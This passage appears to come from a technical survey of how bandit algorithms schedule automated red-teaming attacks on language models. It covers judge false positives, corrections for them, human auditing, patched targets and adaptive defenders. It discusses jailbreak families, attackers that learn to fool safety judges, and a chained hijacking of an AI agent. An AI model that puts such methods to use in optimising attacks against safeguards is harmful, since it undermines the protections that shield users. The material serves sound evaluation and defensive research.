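This matters for scheduling because some attack families change the style of the reply. Role play, for example, tends to produce stories. Suppose a role-play family and a plain family both succeed 30% of the time. The measured rates would be 29% for role play and 42% for the plain family with the HarmBench classifier, but 42% and 37% with Llama Guard. The scheduler would therefore select the plain family more often with the first judge and role play more often with the second. Llama Guard's change comes from only four replies, so its direction is uncertain.

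Eiras and his co-authors also added text to the replies to mislead the judge. WildGuard, the most accurate of the four judges on the original replies, then classified every harmful reply as safe.

Wan and colleagues compared eight judges on 1,040 replies to one kind of attack. A human annotator had labelled 48 of the replies harmful. The table shows four of the judges.

| Judge | Harmful replies caught (of 48) | Harmless replies flagged (of 992) | Share of recorded successes that are real |
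|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 41 | 27 | 60% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 45 | 20 | 69% |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 | 6 | 82% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 13 | 45 | 22% |

Checking for refusal phrases wrongly counted 2.7% of harmless replies as successful attacks, but these errors made up 40% of its recorded successes because fewer than one reply in 20 was harmful. The share of false successes rises as the target resists more attacks.

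The errors also depended on the subject. On one of the two models, the HarmBench classifier missed 16 harmful replies, 14 of which answered requests for misinformation. OpenAI Moderation flagged many refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. A scheduler that chooses harm categories, like the second one in RedTWIZ, would therefore neglect misinformation if it used the HarmBench classifier and waste pulls on weapons if it used OpenAI Moderation. The choice of judge also changed which model looked more vulnerable. However, all the labels came from one annotator, and another person might have labeled some replies differently.

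*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the largest audit, reports the worst results for judges. It used the StrongREJECT judge to select replies from five attack methods and four models, and people then labelled 6,642 of the replies the judge had flagged. Only 1,437 (22%) were harmful. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other judges did little better than guessing. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy on replies to plain requests was 45% for one model and 58% for another.

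In the audit, people labelled only replies that one judge had already counted as successful attacks. This leaves out the many obvious refusals that any judge gets right, so judges may do better than a coin flip across everything a red-teaming tool sees. The audit can't give a false-positive rate for all harmless replies, but it shows how unreliable a recorded success can be, and that the reliability depends on the attack and the target.

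A single accuracy figure can hide such differences. The judge in the trial of 70 attacks by Shukla and colleagues was right on 94.7% of a validation set built from two existing benchmarks. If the judge were wrong on 2% of replies to 60 of the attacks and on 25% of replies to the other ten, its overall accuracy would still be 94.7%. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), a judge agreed with human raters on 94.8% of 97 replies, and all five errors were false positives. The judge recorded 32.3% success in one control condition where the human raters found far less.

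### The judges in RedTWIZ and Red-Bandit

Horal and colleagues tested several judges before choosing the ones that guide RedTWIZ's scheduler. They report recall, also called sensitivity, and precision, the share of recorded successes that are real. Together with accuracy, these figures determine the false-positive rate. The last column shows roughly how many times judge errors multiply the number of trials.

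| Judge | What it detects | Recall (s) | Precision | f | s − f | 1/(s − f)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, untrained for the task | Malicious code | 0.988 | 0.625 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 83 |
| CodeBERT, trained | Malicious code | 0.941 | 0.750 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 4.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained (chosen) | Malicious code | 0.750 | 0.882 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, untrained (chosen) | Malicious explanations | 0.669 | 0.846 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 3.3 |
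| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, untrained | Malicious explanations | 0.271 | 0.860 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 19 |

For malicious code, the judge with the best recall also flagged 88% of the harmless conversations, so its verdicts give almost no information about the attack. The team chose a more precise judge because false positives lead the scheduler to change its plan for no reason. That judge misses a quarter of the malicious code, but a scheduler using it would need only about a thirtieth as many trials as with the high-recall judge.

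Precision is still not quite the right criterion for choosing a judge. Claude had the highest precision for explanations but missed so many of them that s − f was only 0.23. Horal and colleagues chose Llama 3.3 partly because they had to use open models, and it was also the better choice for scheduling.

Precision also depends on how often the target fails. About 59% of the test conversations contained malicious code. If a better-defended target produced it in only 10% of conversations, the chosen judge's precision would fall from 88% to about 37%. An attack family that never succeeded would still appear to succeed 14% of the time.

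Ziakas and colleagues used a version of Llama Guard to reward the ten attack styles during training, and a smaller version to reward the scheduler. For the reported results, they instead checked for refusal phrases on one benchmark and used the HarmBench classifier on the other. They call this independence between the reward and evaluation judges essential, since a tool scored by the measure it learned from will tend to look better than it is.

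The refusal check is a lenient measure, however. It counts a reply as a success even if the model misunderstood the request or answered a harmless version of it. Repeated attempts make this worse, because a single error is enough. If each harmless reply has an independent chance f of being counted, a target that never fails will appear to fail within N attempts with probability

1 − (1 − f)^N

At the 2.7% error rate from Wan and colleagues' data, the chance of at least one judge error in Red-Bandit's ten attempts is 24%, if errors are independent. Red-Bandit's true figure may be higher or lower because its prompts are different.

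On Llama 2 7B, Red-Bandit succeeded within ten attempts on at least 96% of requests when judged by whether replies contained refusal phrases, but on at most 69% of requests from the other benchmark when judged by the HarmBench classifier. The gap may come partly from the different measures and partly from the different requests. Ziakas and his co-authors left out GPT-4o's verdicts because it often marked successful attacks as harmless when the reply had a harmless style. That may have been a good reason, but leaving them out removed a possible check on the refusal-phrase results.

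Enough attempts can make even a very accurate judge useless. *A Coin Flip for Safety* includes an attack that tries up to 10,000 variations of a request. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, all 10,000 attempts together would have a 63% chance of producing at least one recorded success, even against a target that never gives a harmful reply. In one comparison in the paper, this attack had the highest success rate before correction for false positives and the lowest afterwards.

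### False discoveries

False positives affect a scheduler that looks for new failures more than one that counts successes. Real failures repeat, but a judge's mistakes often differ from one another because each comes from some odd feature of a reply. They therefore look like new kinds of failure, and each one adds to the count of failures seen exactly once, which Good-UCB relies on.

The exhausted family from the earlier Good-UCB example succeeds 60% of the time but has only three different failures. If the judge wrongly flags 15% of the family's harmless replies, and each false positive looks different, then 0.40 × 0.15 = 6% of pulls yield a "new" failure, even though the true chance of revealing one is zero. Good-UCB's estimate of that chance stays near 6% however long the campaign runs.

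The other family in that example had about 200 possible failures and succeeded 15% of the time. Even if the judge makes no errors on it, the chance that a pull reveals a new failure falls as the tester finds more of them, and drops below 6% after about 1,200 pulls. The scheduler will then start returning to the exhausted family, even though about 80 real failures in this one are still undiscovered.

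Biologists have the same problem when they count microbe species from DNA. Chiu and Chao (2016) explain in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* that sequencing errors create false species that appear only once, called singletons. They discard the observed singleton count and estimate the true one from the numbers of species seen two, three and four times. A red team could do the same, but only if those counts are reliable, which takes a long campaign with many repeated failures.

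If a scheduler is rewarded only for distinct discoveries, false positives do less damage when they resemble one another. For example, if a judge flags every refusal that mentions a bomb, a sensible grouping will combine those refusals into one false discovery, whereas a reward for any success would count each of them.

Judge errors affect other rewards differently. If only the first success on each request is rewarded, a false positive marks the request as finished, and finding a real failure afterwards earns nothing. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several recorded successes for each request before treating the target as broken. If each had an independent 22% chance of being real, ten would include at least one real success 92% of the time. But errors on the same request are probably not independent, so the true figure may be much lower. A search for the worst failure keeps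 only the highest grade, so one overrated reply can decide the outcome.

### Attackers that learn the judge's mistakes

A bandit with a fixed list of attacks can exploit the judge's errors only by selecting attacks on the list that already fool it, whereas an attacker that trains on the judge's verdicts can produce new ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), one attacker could also choose the text it had to make the target produce. It quickly learned to raise its score through meaningless repetition, which revealed nothing about the defense.

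The evidence from judged conversations is less clear. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compares two versions of an attack, one of which uses a judge's scores to improve itself. Given a harmful and a harmless reply to that version, one of the four judges tested would score the harmful one higher only 48% of the time, compared with 64% for the version that doesn't use a judge. Human ratings of harm also didn't rise consistently as the attacks progressed. But the same was true of attacks without access to a judge, so learning to fool the judge can't be the whole explanation.

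Training on a noisy judge can still produce a better attacker. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) reports a human check of the successes of an attacker optimized this way. Correcting for false positives lowered its success rate, but the attacker still clearly outperformed the method it was built on.

*Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* warns that a false success isn't enough to show that an attacker has exploited the judge. In one task from that study of a financial company's guardrails, the attacker has to smuggle personal data past a detector, and it gets no reward if it cheats by leaving the data out. On other tasks, the judge credited some attacks with breaking a policy that the reply had not broken. The attacker may have learned to cause such errors, or the judge may simply have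 been wrong.

A tester could find out by checking random samples of recorded successes from early and late in training. If the share of real successes falls, the attacker is probably moving towards the judge's mistakes. Both samples have to come from the same attack family, because a scheduler that shifts pulls from A to B in the earlier example also lowers the overall share, even though no attack has changed.

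### Human checks within each family

The most dependable remedy is for people to check a random sample of replies from every attack family. Checking only the doubtful or interesting ones can give a biased result however many there are, which is the other half of the theorem by Ao and colleagues. They correct for this by recording the probability π that each reply had of being checked, and averaging

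F + (A/π)·(Y − F)

over all replies from a family. F is the judge's verdict, Y is the human label, and A is 1 if someone checked the reply and 0 if not. A reply with a one-in-ten chance of being checked therefore gets ten times the correction.

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 attacks from each family in the earlier example, and people check every recorded success and a random tenth of the other replies. The table shows the expected results.

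| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded successes | 108 | 180 |
| Replies checked | 197 | 262 |
| Harmful replies among those checked | 91 | 36 |
| Simple average of the checks | 46% | 14% |
| Weighted estimate | 10% | 4% |

The weighted estimates recover the true rates. Although the judge ranks the families wrongly, using it reduces the human checks needed for the same precision from about 1,000, with a simple random sample, to about 460.

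This method assumes that every reply has some chance of being checked, that the tester knows that chance, and that the human label is what the tester wants to measure. It makes no assumption about the judge's accuracy. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a related method with biased judges, judges that made similar errors, and judges that all failed on the same 8% of cases. The estimates remained valid each time because a bad judge only makes the checks less efficient.

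Human labels also have limits. The annotator in Wan and colleagues' study couldn't always tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was false. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the labels measured whether the model complied, so code that would never run could still count as harmful.

The checks also have to happen during the campaign to help the scheduler. An earlier version of *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao et al., 2026) includes a simulation in which a method that used only the judge never found the best arm. Directing more checks to the cases where they were most informative cost about 10% less than checking at a fixed rate. Checking only recorded successes costs even less, and it preserves the ranking if the judge misses the same share of harmful replies in every family. The results for replies rewritten as stories suggest that this share often differs between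 families.

### Correcting the recorded rate

If the tester knows s and f, solving the equation for p gives the true rate:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper. It converts B's 18% back to (0.18 − 0.15)/0.75 = 4%, and A's 10.8% back to 10%. In practice, the tester estimates s and f from a calibration set of replies that people have labeled.

The tester has to estimate the judge's error rates separately for each family. If the tester uses the average false-positive rate of 0.085 for both, the corrected rates are 3% for A and 12% for B, so B still looks better. A correction with the same s and f for every family never changes the ranking, because it shifts and rescales all the observed rates in the same way.

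Estimating separate rates for each family takes many labels. With 50 harmless replies from family B, the standard error of f is about 5 percentage points, which becomes 6.5 points in the corrected success rate, more than the true gap between A and B. Reducing the error in the corrected rate to one point would take about 2,100 labelled harmless replies. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for the corrected rate and a way to narrow it by choosing how to divide the labels between harmful and harmless examples.

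The estimator also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates in the campaign as on the calibration set, which is doubtful if the attacks change. The estimator becomes unstable when s and f are close together, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes. With the judge that Horal and colleagues rejected for malicious code, a one-point error in the observed rate would become a nine-point error in the corrected rate.

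The estimator cannot recover the true defect rate when the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which tested agents that carry out transactions, reports a batch in which people confirmed 23 defects and the judge found none. The corrected rate for that batch was zero or below.

### Adding more judges

A tester can send every recorded success to a second judge and count it only if both agree. If the second judge has the same error rates as the first but makes its errors independently, B's false-positive rate falls from 15% to 2.3%. A's recorded success rate is then 8.1% and B's is 5.4%, which is the right order. Sensitivity also falls, to 81%, because the second judge checks only recorded successes and can't recover any that the first judge missed.

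Judges tend to make the same mistakes, though. If the second judge repeats 60% of the first one's false positives, A's measured rate is 9.2% and B's is 11.9%, so B is ahead again. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, three judges were right on 51% to 59% of a balanced sample, but on only 17% to 30% of the replies that all the other judges got wrong. Requiring agreement among models from different developers, as *AutoRISE* does, may reduce these shared errors but won't reliably eliminate them.

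Another option is to use one judge for scheduling and a different one for the final report, as Ziakas and colleagues did. Padmakumar and colleagues trained their attacker on a language model's verdicts but used separate detectors to measure success on unfamiliar goals. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) used a separate judge and added human checks.

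Rescoring the results with a second judge at the end makes the reported success rate more credible, provided that the two judges don't share their errors, but it doesn't change which attacks the scheduler ran. If the first judge's errors led the scheduler to give most of the budget to strategy B, rescoring with a better judge will correctly show that B rarely works, but the tester will still have few results from strategy A.

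### Bandits designed for corrupted rewards

Some bandit algorithms are designed to account for false rewards. The version of Thompson sampling by Gajane and colleagues randomly draws an observed success rate for each arm, uses that arm's error rates to convert it to a true success rate, and then compares the arms. For A and B, this is the Rogan–Gladen correction applied inside the scheduler.

It would favor A, but only if the tester supplies the right error rates. If the tester believed that B's false-positive rate was 10% when it was really 15%, an observed rate of 18% would convert to 10%, and B would look as good as A. *Local Differential Privacy for Sequential Decision Making in a Changing Environment* (2023) extends the approach to rewards that change over time, but the scheduler must still know the current error rates.

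Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018) give an algorithm that doesn't need known error rates in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*. They assume that most rewards are genuine and that an adversary changes some of them, as in click fraud. A few false rewards at the start can make UCB abandon the best arm. Their algorithm runs several copies of a simpler method at different speeds. The slower copies receive fewer of the false rewards and can override the faster ones. The algorithm's regret grows in proportion to the total corruption C, the sum over rounds of the largest change to any arm's reward.

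This suits a brief fault, such as a judge that marks everything as harmful for ten minutes, but not a judge that is always wrong about the same family, because C then keeps growing. In the example, errors on B alone would bring C to about 148 in 1,000 rounds, and the guarantee would allow regret larger than the number of rounds. Lykouris and colleagues also count the altered rewards as what the scheduler earns, but a false success is worth nothing to a red team.

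With a permanent bias, a scheduler without outside information can at most detect that it can't tell the arms apart. *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits* (Altschuler, Brunel and Malek, 2018) defines the effective gap between two arms as the gap between them minus the largest possible bias of each. If judge errors can move each family's rate by up to 5 points, a tester can't reliably rank families that are less than 10 points apart. *Mean-based Best Arm Identification in Stochastic Bandits under Reward Contamination* (2021) assumes that false rewards never change which arm is best, so it doesn't cover the case of A and B.

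*Beyond Static Bias* (2026) lets the scheduler choose on each pull between a judge that uses few resources and a verifier that uses more. Its simulated judge improves with use but has a permanent bias on each arm, and only the verifier provides correct verdicts. In red-teaming, the verifier would usually be a person, so the scheduler would have to allocate two budgets, one for attacks and one for human checks.

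## Rewards that change: patched models, exhausted attacks and learning attackers

Even a perfect judge's scores can mislead a scheduler if the developer later changes the target. UCB, Thompson sampling and EXP3 give the first result of a campaign as much weight as the latest one, which works while success rates stay constant but hurts performance when they change.

Rewards can change for four reasons. The developer can patch the target, which may weaken several related attack families at once. A family can run out of new failures to find. An attacker that learns can improve with practice. A defender can also adjust to the attacks it sees, so the tester's choices affect which attacks work next.

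*Stochastic Rising Bandits* (Metelli, Trovò and colleagues, 2022) calls an arm rested if its average reward changes only when the scheduler pulls it, and restless if that average changes with time whether or not the scheduler pulls the arm.

| Change | Type of arm | Bandit model | Also in fuzzing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patch weakens related families | Restless, with sudden jumps | Piecewise-stationary bandit | Rarely within a campaign |
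| A family runs out of new failures | Rested, falling | Rotting bandit | Yes, nearly always |
| An attacker improves with practice | Rested, rising | Rising bandit | To some extent |
| A defender reacts to attacks | Depends on the tester's earlier choices | Adaptive adversary | No |

Fuzzers improve a little as they run because each new seed lets them start deeper in the program. Developers patch programs too, but a tester usually fuzzes the same build throughout a run and knows when the next one arrives.

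### How long a patched attack stays on top

Suppose family A has succeeded in 80 of 100 pulls and family B in 30 of 100. The developer then trains the target to resist A, and A's success rate drops to zero. Under Thompson sampling with flat priors, the mean estimate of A's success rate after n more failures is 81/(102 + n), while B's is 31/102, or about 0.30. A's estimate falls below B's only after 165 failures. After 100 failures, the scheduler would still choose A about 96% of the time. UCB1 reacts sooner because A's bonus shrinks with each pull, but it still needs 101 failures before it tries B.

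If the scheduler averages only A's last 50 pulls, about 40 of which were successes, each new failure replaces an old result, and A's average falls below B's after about 32 failures. B would have succeeded 30% of the time, so the scheduler misses about 10 successes before it switches, compared with about 50 when it uses the full record.

The delay is longer when one patch stops several families. If the same training also stops family C, which had succeeded in 60 of 100 pulls, the scheduler needs another 99 failures to rank C below B, because failures with A do not lower its estimate for C.

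*Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (Mendelson and Tadmor, 2025) studies this effect. A scheduler that explores for a while and then commits to one arm is the extreme case, because it can't correct itself. The main trial by Shukla and colleagues also fixed the scheduler's choice probabilities after exploration, so the scheduler would not have adjusted to a patch made between the two stages.

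### Forgetting old results

Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, analyze two versions of UCB that forget. Sliding-window UCB uses only the last τ pulls. For rewards between 0 and 1, its index is

index of a = (average reward of a in the window) + √(ξ·ln(min(t, τ)) / N_a)

where t is the number of pulls so far, N_a is the number of pulls in the window that went to arm a, and ξ sets the size of the bonus. Discounted UCB keeps every result but multiplies its weight by γ, a number slightly below 1, after each new pull. With γ = 0.98, a result loses half its weight after 34 pulls.

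The window in sliding-window UCB covers the last τ pulls across all arms, whereas the 50-pull window in the example covered one arm. If the scheduler stops using an arm, a separate window for each arm would keep that arm's last 50 results indefinitely. The shared window eventually discards them, and the scheduler has to try the arm again.

The tester has to choose τ or γ, and the best values depend on the campaign's length and the number of changes. *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2019) gives formulas for both. For 1,000 attacks and one change, the formulas give a window of 166 attacks or a γ of about 0.992. With seven attack families, that window holds only about 24 attacks per family if the scheduler spreads them evenly.

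Regret is also measured against a stricter benchmark, a policy that switches to the new best arm at every change instead of the best single arm over the whole campaign. When the gaps between arms are fixed and the tester tunes the algorithms well, their regret grows roughly as √(Υ·T), apart from logarithmic factors, where Υ is the number of changes and T the number of pulls. Garivier and Moulines prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √T once the arms' rewards can change.

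### EXP3.S

EXP3's guarantee is only relative to the best single arm. EXP3 can also be slow to switch arms, because an arm that has built up a very large weight keeps it after the rewards stop. EXP3.S, a variant by Auer and colleagues, gives every arm a small share of the total weight after each pull, so no arm falls so far behind that it needs hundreds of pulls to catch up.

EXP3.S needs no assumption about when or how the rewards change, provided that they don't depend on the tester's choices. Garivier and Moulines quote its bound on expected regret as

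2·√(e − 1)·√(K·T·(Υ·ln(K·T) + e))

for K arms. With seven arms, 1,000 pulls and one change, this is about 750 lost successes, so the guarantee is almost useless for a campaign of that size.

According to *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015), sliding-window UCB and discounted UCB, which discard or down-weight old rewards, had far lower regret in Garivier and Moulines' simulations than plain UCB1 and the EXP3 family. Sliding-window UCB did slightly better than discounted UCB. The EXP3 family's higher regret fits the fuzzing results, in which algorithms designed for an adversary did worst.

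### The cost of forgetting when nothing has changed

A short memory also discards good evidence. Suppose two families succeed 60% and 50% of the time throughout a campaign. After 500 pulls of each, the weaker family would have the better record less than 0.1% of the time. If only the last 50 pulls of each counted, this would happen about 16% of the time, however long the campaign ran. A scheduler that always followed the windowed averages would lose about 16 successes per 1,000 pulls for no benefit.

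Mendelson and Tadmor prove that no choice of window avoids the problem. A long window reacts slowly to a change, and a short one forces the scheduler to keep relearning which arms are inferior. With at most one change, the worst-case regret of sliding-window UCB is at least

(1/20)·min(T, (K·ln T)^(1/3)·T^(2/3))

for every window of at least K pulls, while the regret of EXP3.S grows only about as fast as √T. This doesn't contradict the earlier √(Υ·T) result, because here the gap between arms can be as small as the worst case requires.

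EXP3.S has the better guarantee for very long campaigns. But for seven arms and 1,000 pulls, the lower bound for sliding-window UCB is only 18 lost successes and the upper bound for EXP3.S is about 750, so the theory doesn't determine which would do better at that length.

### Detecting a change and restarting

A scheduler can keep its full record until the evidence suggests a change and then start again, instead of always forgetting old results. Besson and colleagues do this with GLR-klUCB, which combines a refined version of UCB with a statistical test. The test detects a change when two success rates, one before some point and one after it, explain an arm's results much better than a single rate does. Unlike the earlier algorithms CUSUM-UCB and M-UCB, GLR-klUCB needs no advance estimate of the size of the change.

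A scheduler can detect a change much faster from a run of failures than by waiting for an average to fall. If a family succeeds 80% of the time, the chance of eight failures in a row is about 1 in 390,000. A rule that restarted the family's arm after such a run would raise a false alarm in only about 0.2% of 1,000-pull campaigns.

For a family that rarely succeeds, eight straight failures are little evidence of a change. At a success rate of 5%, the next eight attacks all fail 66% of the time, and it takes about 250 straight failures to give evidence as strong as eight give for a family that often succeeds. Change detection is therefore of little use on a target that already resists nearly everything.

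The scheduler must also decide which records to erase. A local restart erases only the record of the arm that changed, while a global restart erases all of them. If a patch stops both A and C, a local restart of A leaves C's misleading record in place. A global restart fixes that but also erases B's record, which is still accurate. A tester who knows that A and C rely on the same trick could restart just those two. Their averages would then fall below B's after two failures each, though Thompson sampling would still try them occasionally because the restarted distributions are wide.

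With global restarts, Besson and colleagues prove that regret grows at most as

√(T·K·Υ·ln T) / Δ²

where Δ is the size of the smallest change. The algorithm doesn't have to know the number of changes in advance. But because of the Δ² term, the guarantee is weak when changes are small, and the version with local restarts has a slightly weaker one. Both versions were competitive with the best existing algorithms in the paper's simulations.

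### Why patched attacks need occasional retesting

A scheduler that has dropped an arm gets no more results from it, so a change detector cannot reveal whether the arm starts to work again. In a simple example from Mendelson and Tadmor, one arm always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives 0 in the first half of the campaign and 1 in the second. Epsilon-greedy loses at least an eighth of a success per pull on average in such cases, whatever the value of ε. It rarely retests the second arm if ε is small, and if ε is large it wastes pulls on bad arms and records many zeros that later successes must outweigh.

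A scheduler that is better at avoiding inferior arms is more vulnerable to changes in rewards. Garivier and Moulines prove that if an algorithm's regret grows only logarithmically when rewards are fixed, its regret must grow at least in proportion to T/ln T in some cases where rewards change.

If success rates could only fall, the scheduler wouldn't need to retest arms it rarely uses. A drop in its most-used arm would show up in its results, and a drop in a rarely used one wouldn't matter. Assuming that rates only fall might seem reasonable for red-teaming, since developers mostly try to make models safer.

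But attacks can become more effective again. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 attack methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that success rates were generally lower on newer models. However, attacks sometimes succeeded less often on smaller models than on larger ones because the smaller models couldn't follow complicated instructions with several steps. An attack that fails for this reason may work on a more capable successor. A weakness can also become useful in combination with another. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI's engineers considered certain flaws in an agent unexploitable because of existing safeguards, until researchers combined them with a known hijacking technique.

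Besson and colleagues suggest pulling every arm once every √(K·T/Υ) pulls, up to a constant factor. For seven families (K), 1,000 attacks (T) and one change (Υ), this means testing each family once every 84 attacks, or about 12 times in total. If an old attack has recovered to a 30% success rate, five tests have an 83% chance of producing at least one success. If it has recovered only to 5%, it takes 59 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

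The scheduler should evaluate these tests separately from the old record, because after 165 failures, one new success raises A's average only from 0.303 to 0.306. If an attack that the developer was supposed to have fixed succeeds, the scheduler should restart that arm, or at least test it a few more times.

### Families that run out of new failures

If the tester rewards only new failures, each discovery makes the next one less likely. *Rotting Bandits* (2017) studies arms of this kind, whose average reward stays the same or falls with each pull. The best policy is to pull the arm with the highest current average reward at each step.

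Seznec, Locatelli and colleagues (2018), in *Rotting bandits are not harder than stochastic ones*, give an algorithm called FEWA. It chooses each arm as follows:

1. Compare the arms on their most recent reward alone, and drop any that is clearly worse than the best.
2. Compare the remaining arms on their last two rewards, then their last three, and so on, dropping the clearly worse ones each time.
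3. Stop when the comparison uses every result of one of the remaining arms, and pull that arm.

The recent results can show that a once-good arm has declined, while the longer averages detect small but lasting differences. With K arms and T pulls, regret grows no faster than √(K·T), apart from a logarithmic factor. This roughly matches the best possible guarantee for arms that never change.

In a short campaign, FEWA behaves like round robin. With rewards of 0 or 1 and the settings in the proof, an arm is "clearly worse" at pull 300 only if its average over h results is more than 2·√(14.3/h) below another arm's. FEWA therefore can't drop even an arm that always fails in favor of one that always succeeds until each has nearly 60 results. With seven families, that takes about 400 pulls. A tester could use narrower margins, but the proof's guarantee would no longer hold.

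Good-UCB, the scheduler for new failures, can react sooner than FEWA because its estimate of what is left to find can fall before an arm's yield visibly drops. Both lose their guarantees if the attack families share weaknesses.

### Attackers that improve with practice

Early results understate what an attacker that trains during the campaign could achieve. Metelli and colleagues study rising bandits, in which each pull either improves an arm or leaves it unchanged. The best policy is to pull one arm for the whole campaign, since pulling the others does not improve it. Which arm is best depends on the budget, because an arm that improves slowly may be best only in a long campaign.

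Their algorithm, R-ed-UCB, estimates how good an arm would be now if it had received every pull so far. For rewards without noise, the index is

index of a = (latest reward) + (t − n_a)·(latest improvement per pull)

where t is the current round and n_a is the number of pulls of a. Suppose that at round 100 an attacker has practiced family A 20 times. Its success rate is 20% and rising by half a percentage point per pull. A's index is 0.20 + 80 × 0.005 = 0.60, so the algorithm prefers A to a family with a steady 40%.

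The slope is hard to measure when real results are 0 or 1. If the tester compares two consecutive blocks of 20 attacks at a success rate of about 20%, the standard error is about 0.6 percentage points per pull, which is larger than the improvement.

The index is a safe upper estimate only if improvements shrink over time, so that the latest one is at least as large as any still to come. Under further conditions on how fast arms improve, regret grows roughly as T^(2/3). Metelli and colleagues prove that if improvements don't shrink, any algorithm can lose a fixed fraction of the possible reward, because a poor record doesn't show whether an arm is about to improve.

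Attackers may well learn slowly at first and faster later. In one of Tava's training runs, the attacker's first attempt succeeded on only 4% of test behaviors after four rounds of training, up from zero. In another run, it succeeded on 85% after 12 rounds. The runs may have differed in other ways, and the defenders were learning too. But if 4% after four rounds is typical, most of the second run's improvement came after round four, and a scheduler that extrapolated from the first four rounds would have stopped using the attacker.

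If the same attacker model runs several attack families, practice on one may also improve its performance on others. For example, practice on role play could make it better at gradual escalation, which would violate the assumption that an arm improves only when the scheduler pulls it.

### Defenders that react

The usual guarantees for EXP3 and EXP3.S are meaningful if the adversary sets every arm's rewards for all rounds in advance, regardless of what the tester does. A defender that learns from the attacks it receives breaks that condition.

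Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, explain why standard regret can mislead when the service reacts to earlier attacks. Suppose families A and B each succeed 60% of the time when unblocked, but the service blocks whichever family it saw in the previous attack. A tester who always uses A has no successes after the first attack. Standard regret counts a loss of 0.6 successes for each later attack, because B was unblocked each time. But a tester who had always used B would also have had no successes after the first attack. Standard regret leaves this out because it calculates B's successes as if the service were still reacting to A.

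Policy regret corrects the comparison by using what the other choices would have earned if the defender had reacted to them too. Arora and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against every reacting defender. In their proof, the rewards in all later rounds depend on the tester's first move. A service that permanently bans an account after one suspicious prompt comes close to this case, because no later choice of attack can make up for the mistake.

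Policy regret can be bounded if the defender's responses depend only on the last m attacks. The scheduler uses the same family for a block of more than m attacks and treats the block's average as a single reward, so choices from earlier blocks affect only the first m attacks in each block. With EXP3, policy regret then grows as T^(2/3). But 1,000 attacks in blocks of 50 allow only 20 decisions, and when a developer trains the model on old attacks, those attacks affect its responses for a very long time.

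Even low policy regret may not be enough, because the comparison is still with a single arm. In the example, alternating between A and B succeeds 60% of the time, far more often than using either family alone.

### Developers and outside testers

A developer who tests successive versions of a model doesn't need to detect the changes and can restart the scheduler with each version, keeping a weakened form of the old record. If the record keeps a tenth of its weight, for example, A's 80 successes in 100 attacks count as 8 in 10, and B's 30 in 100 count as 3 in 10. If the new version resists A completely, A's average then falls below B's after 16 failures, instead of 165 with the full record. If nothing has changed, the scheduler still favors A from the first attack.

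Some outside testers have similar knowledge. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, access to the company's systems at several stages of development.

Other testers may see only a public service that changes without notice. They could periodically rerun a fixed set of old attacks. If 20 of these normally produce about 16 successes, 10 or fewer would occur by chance only about 0.3% of the time. The check takes 20 calls and reveals a change even if the scheduler has moved on to other families, but it can't detect a patch that affects only attacks outside the set.

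### RedTWIZ over three tournaments

The competition that Horal and colleagues entered with RedTWIZ is a rare record of one attack tool against defenders that other teams kept improving.

| | First tournament | Second tournament | Third tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Four families | Seven families | Refined families and one new one |
| Scheduler | None | UCB for families | UCB for families, epsilon-greedy for harm categories |
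| Score from automatic code analysis | 10.8% | 28.7% | 7.8% |
| Final success rate | 27.83% | 34.93% | 12.29% |

The final success rate fell by almost two thirds between the second and third tournaments. Horal and colleagues attribute the lower code-analysis score partly to more resilient defenders. That is plausible, but the tournaments don't isolate the effect of more resilient defenders, because the attacks and the scheduler also changed.

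The scoring is another complication. Between the first and second tournaments, the automatic code-analysis score nearly tripled, but the final rate, which combines that score with human annotation, rose by only a quarter. The judge that guided the scheduler probably changed as well, since its training data included conversations from the second tournament. The team also warns against strictly comparing its tournament results with its tests of general-purpose models, which used different scoring.

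Some defenders may have become stricter about everything, since Horal and colleagues found that they often refused harmless prompts too. Such a defender lowers the success rate of every attack family without having learned anything about a particular attack.

The tournaments also provide little evidence of how well UCB adapts to change. The practice stage gave the scheduler fresh results against the current defenders, so it didn't have to correct what it had learned in the previous tournament.

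### How quickly targets change

A developer can patch a model during a red-teaming campaign. OpenAI describes a chain of weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation exploited with a success rate of about 50%. OpenAI fixed them within one business day of the report. After the fix, a scheduler that had learned to favor this attack would have been relying on outdated results.

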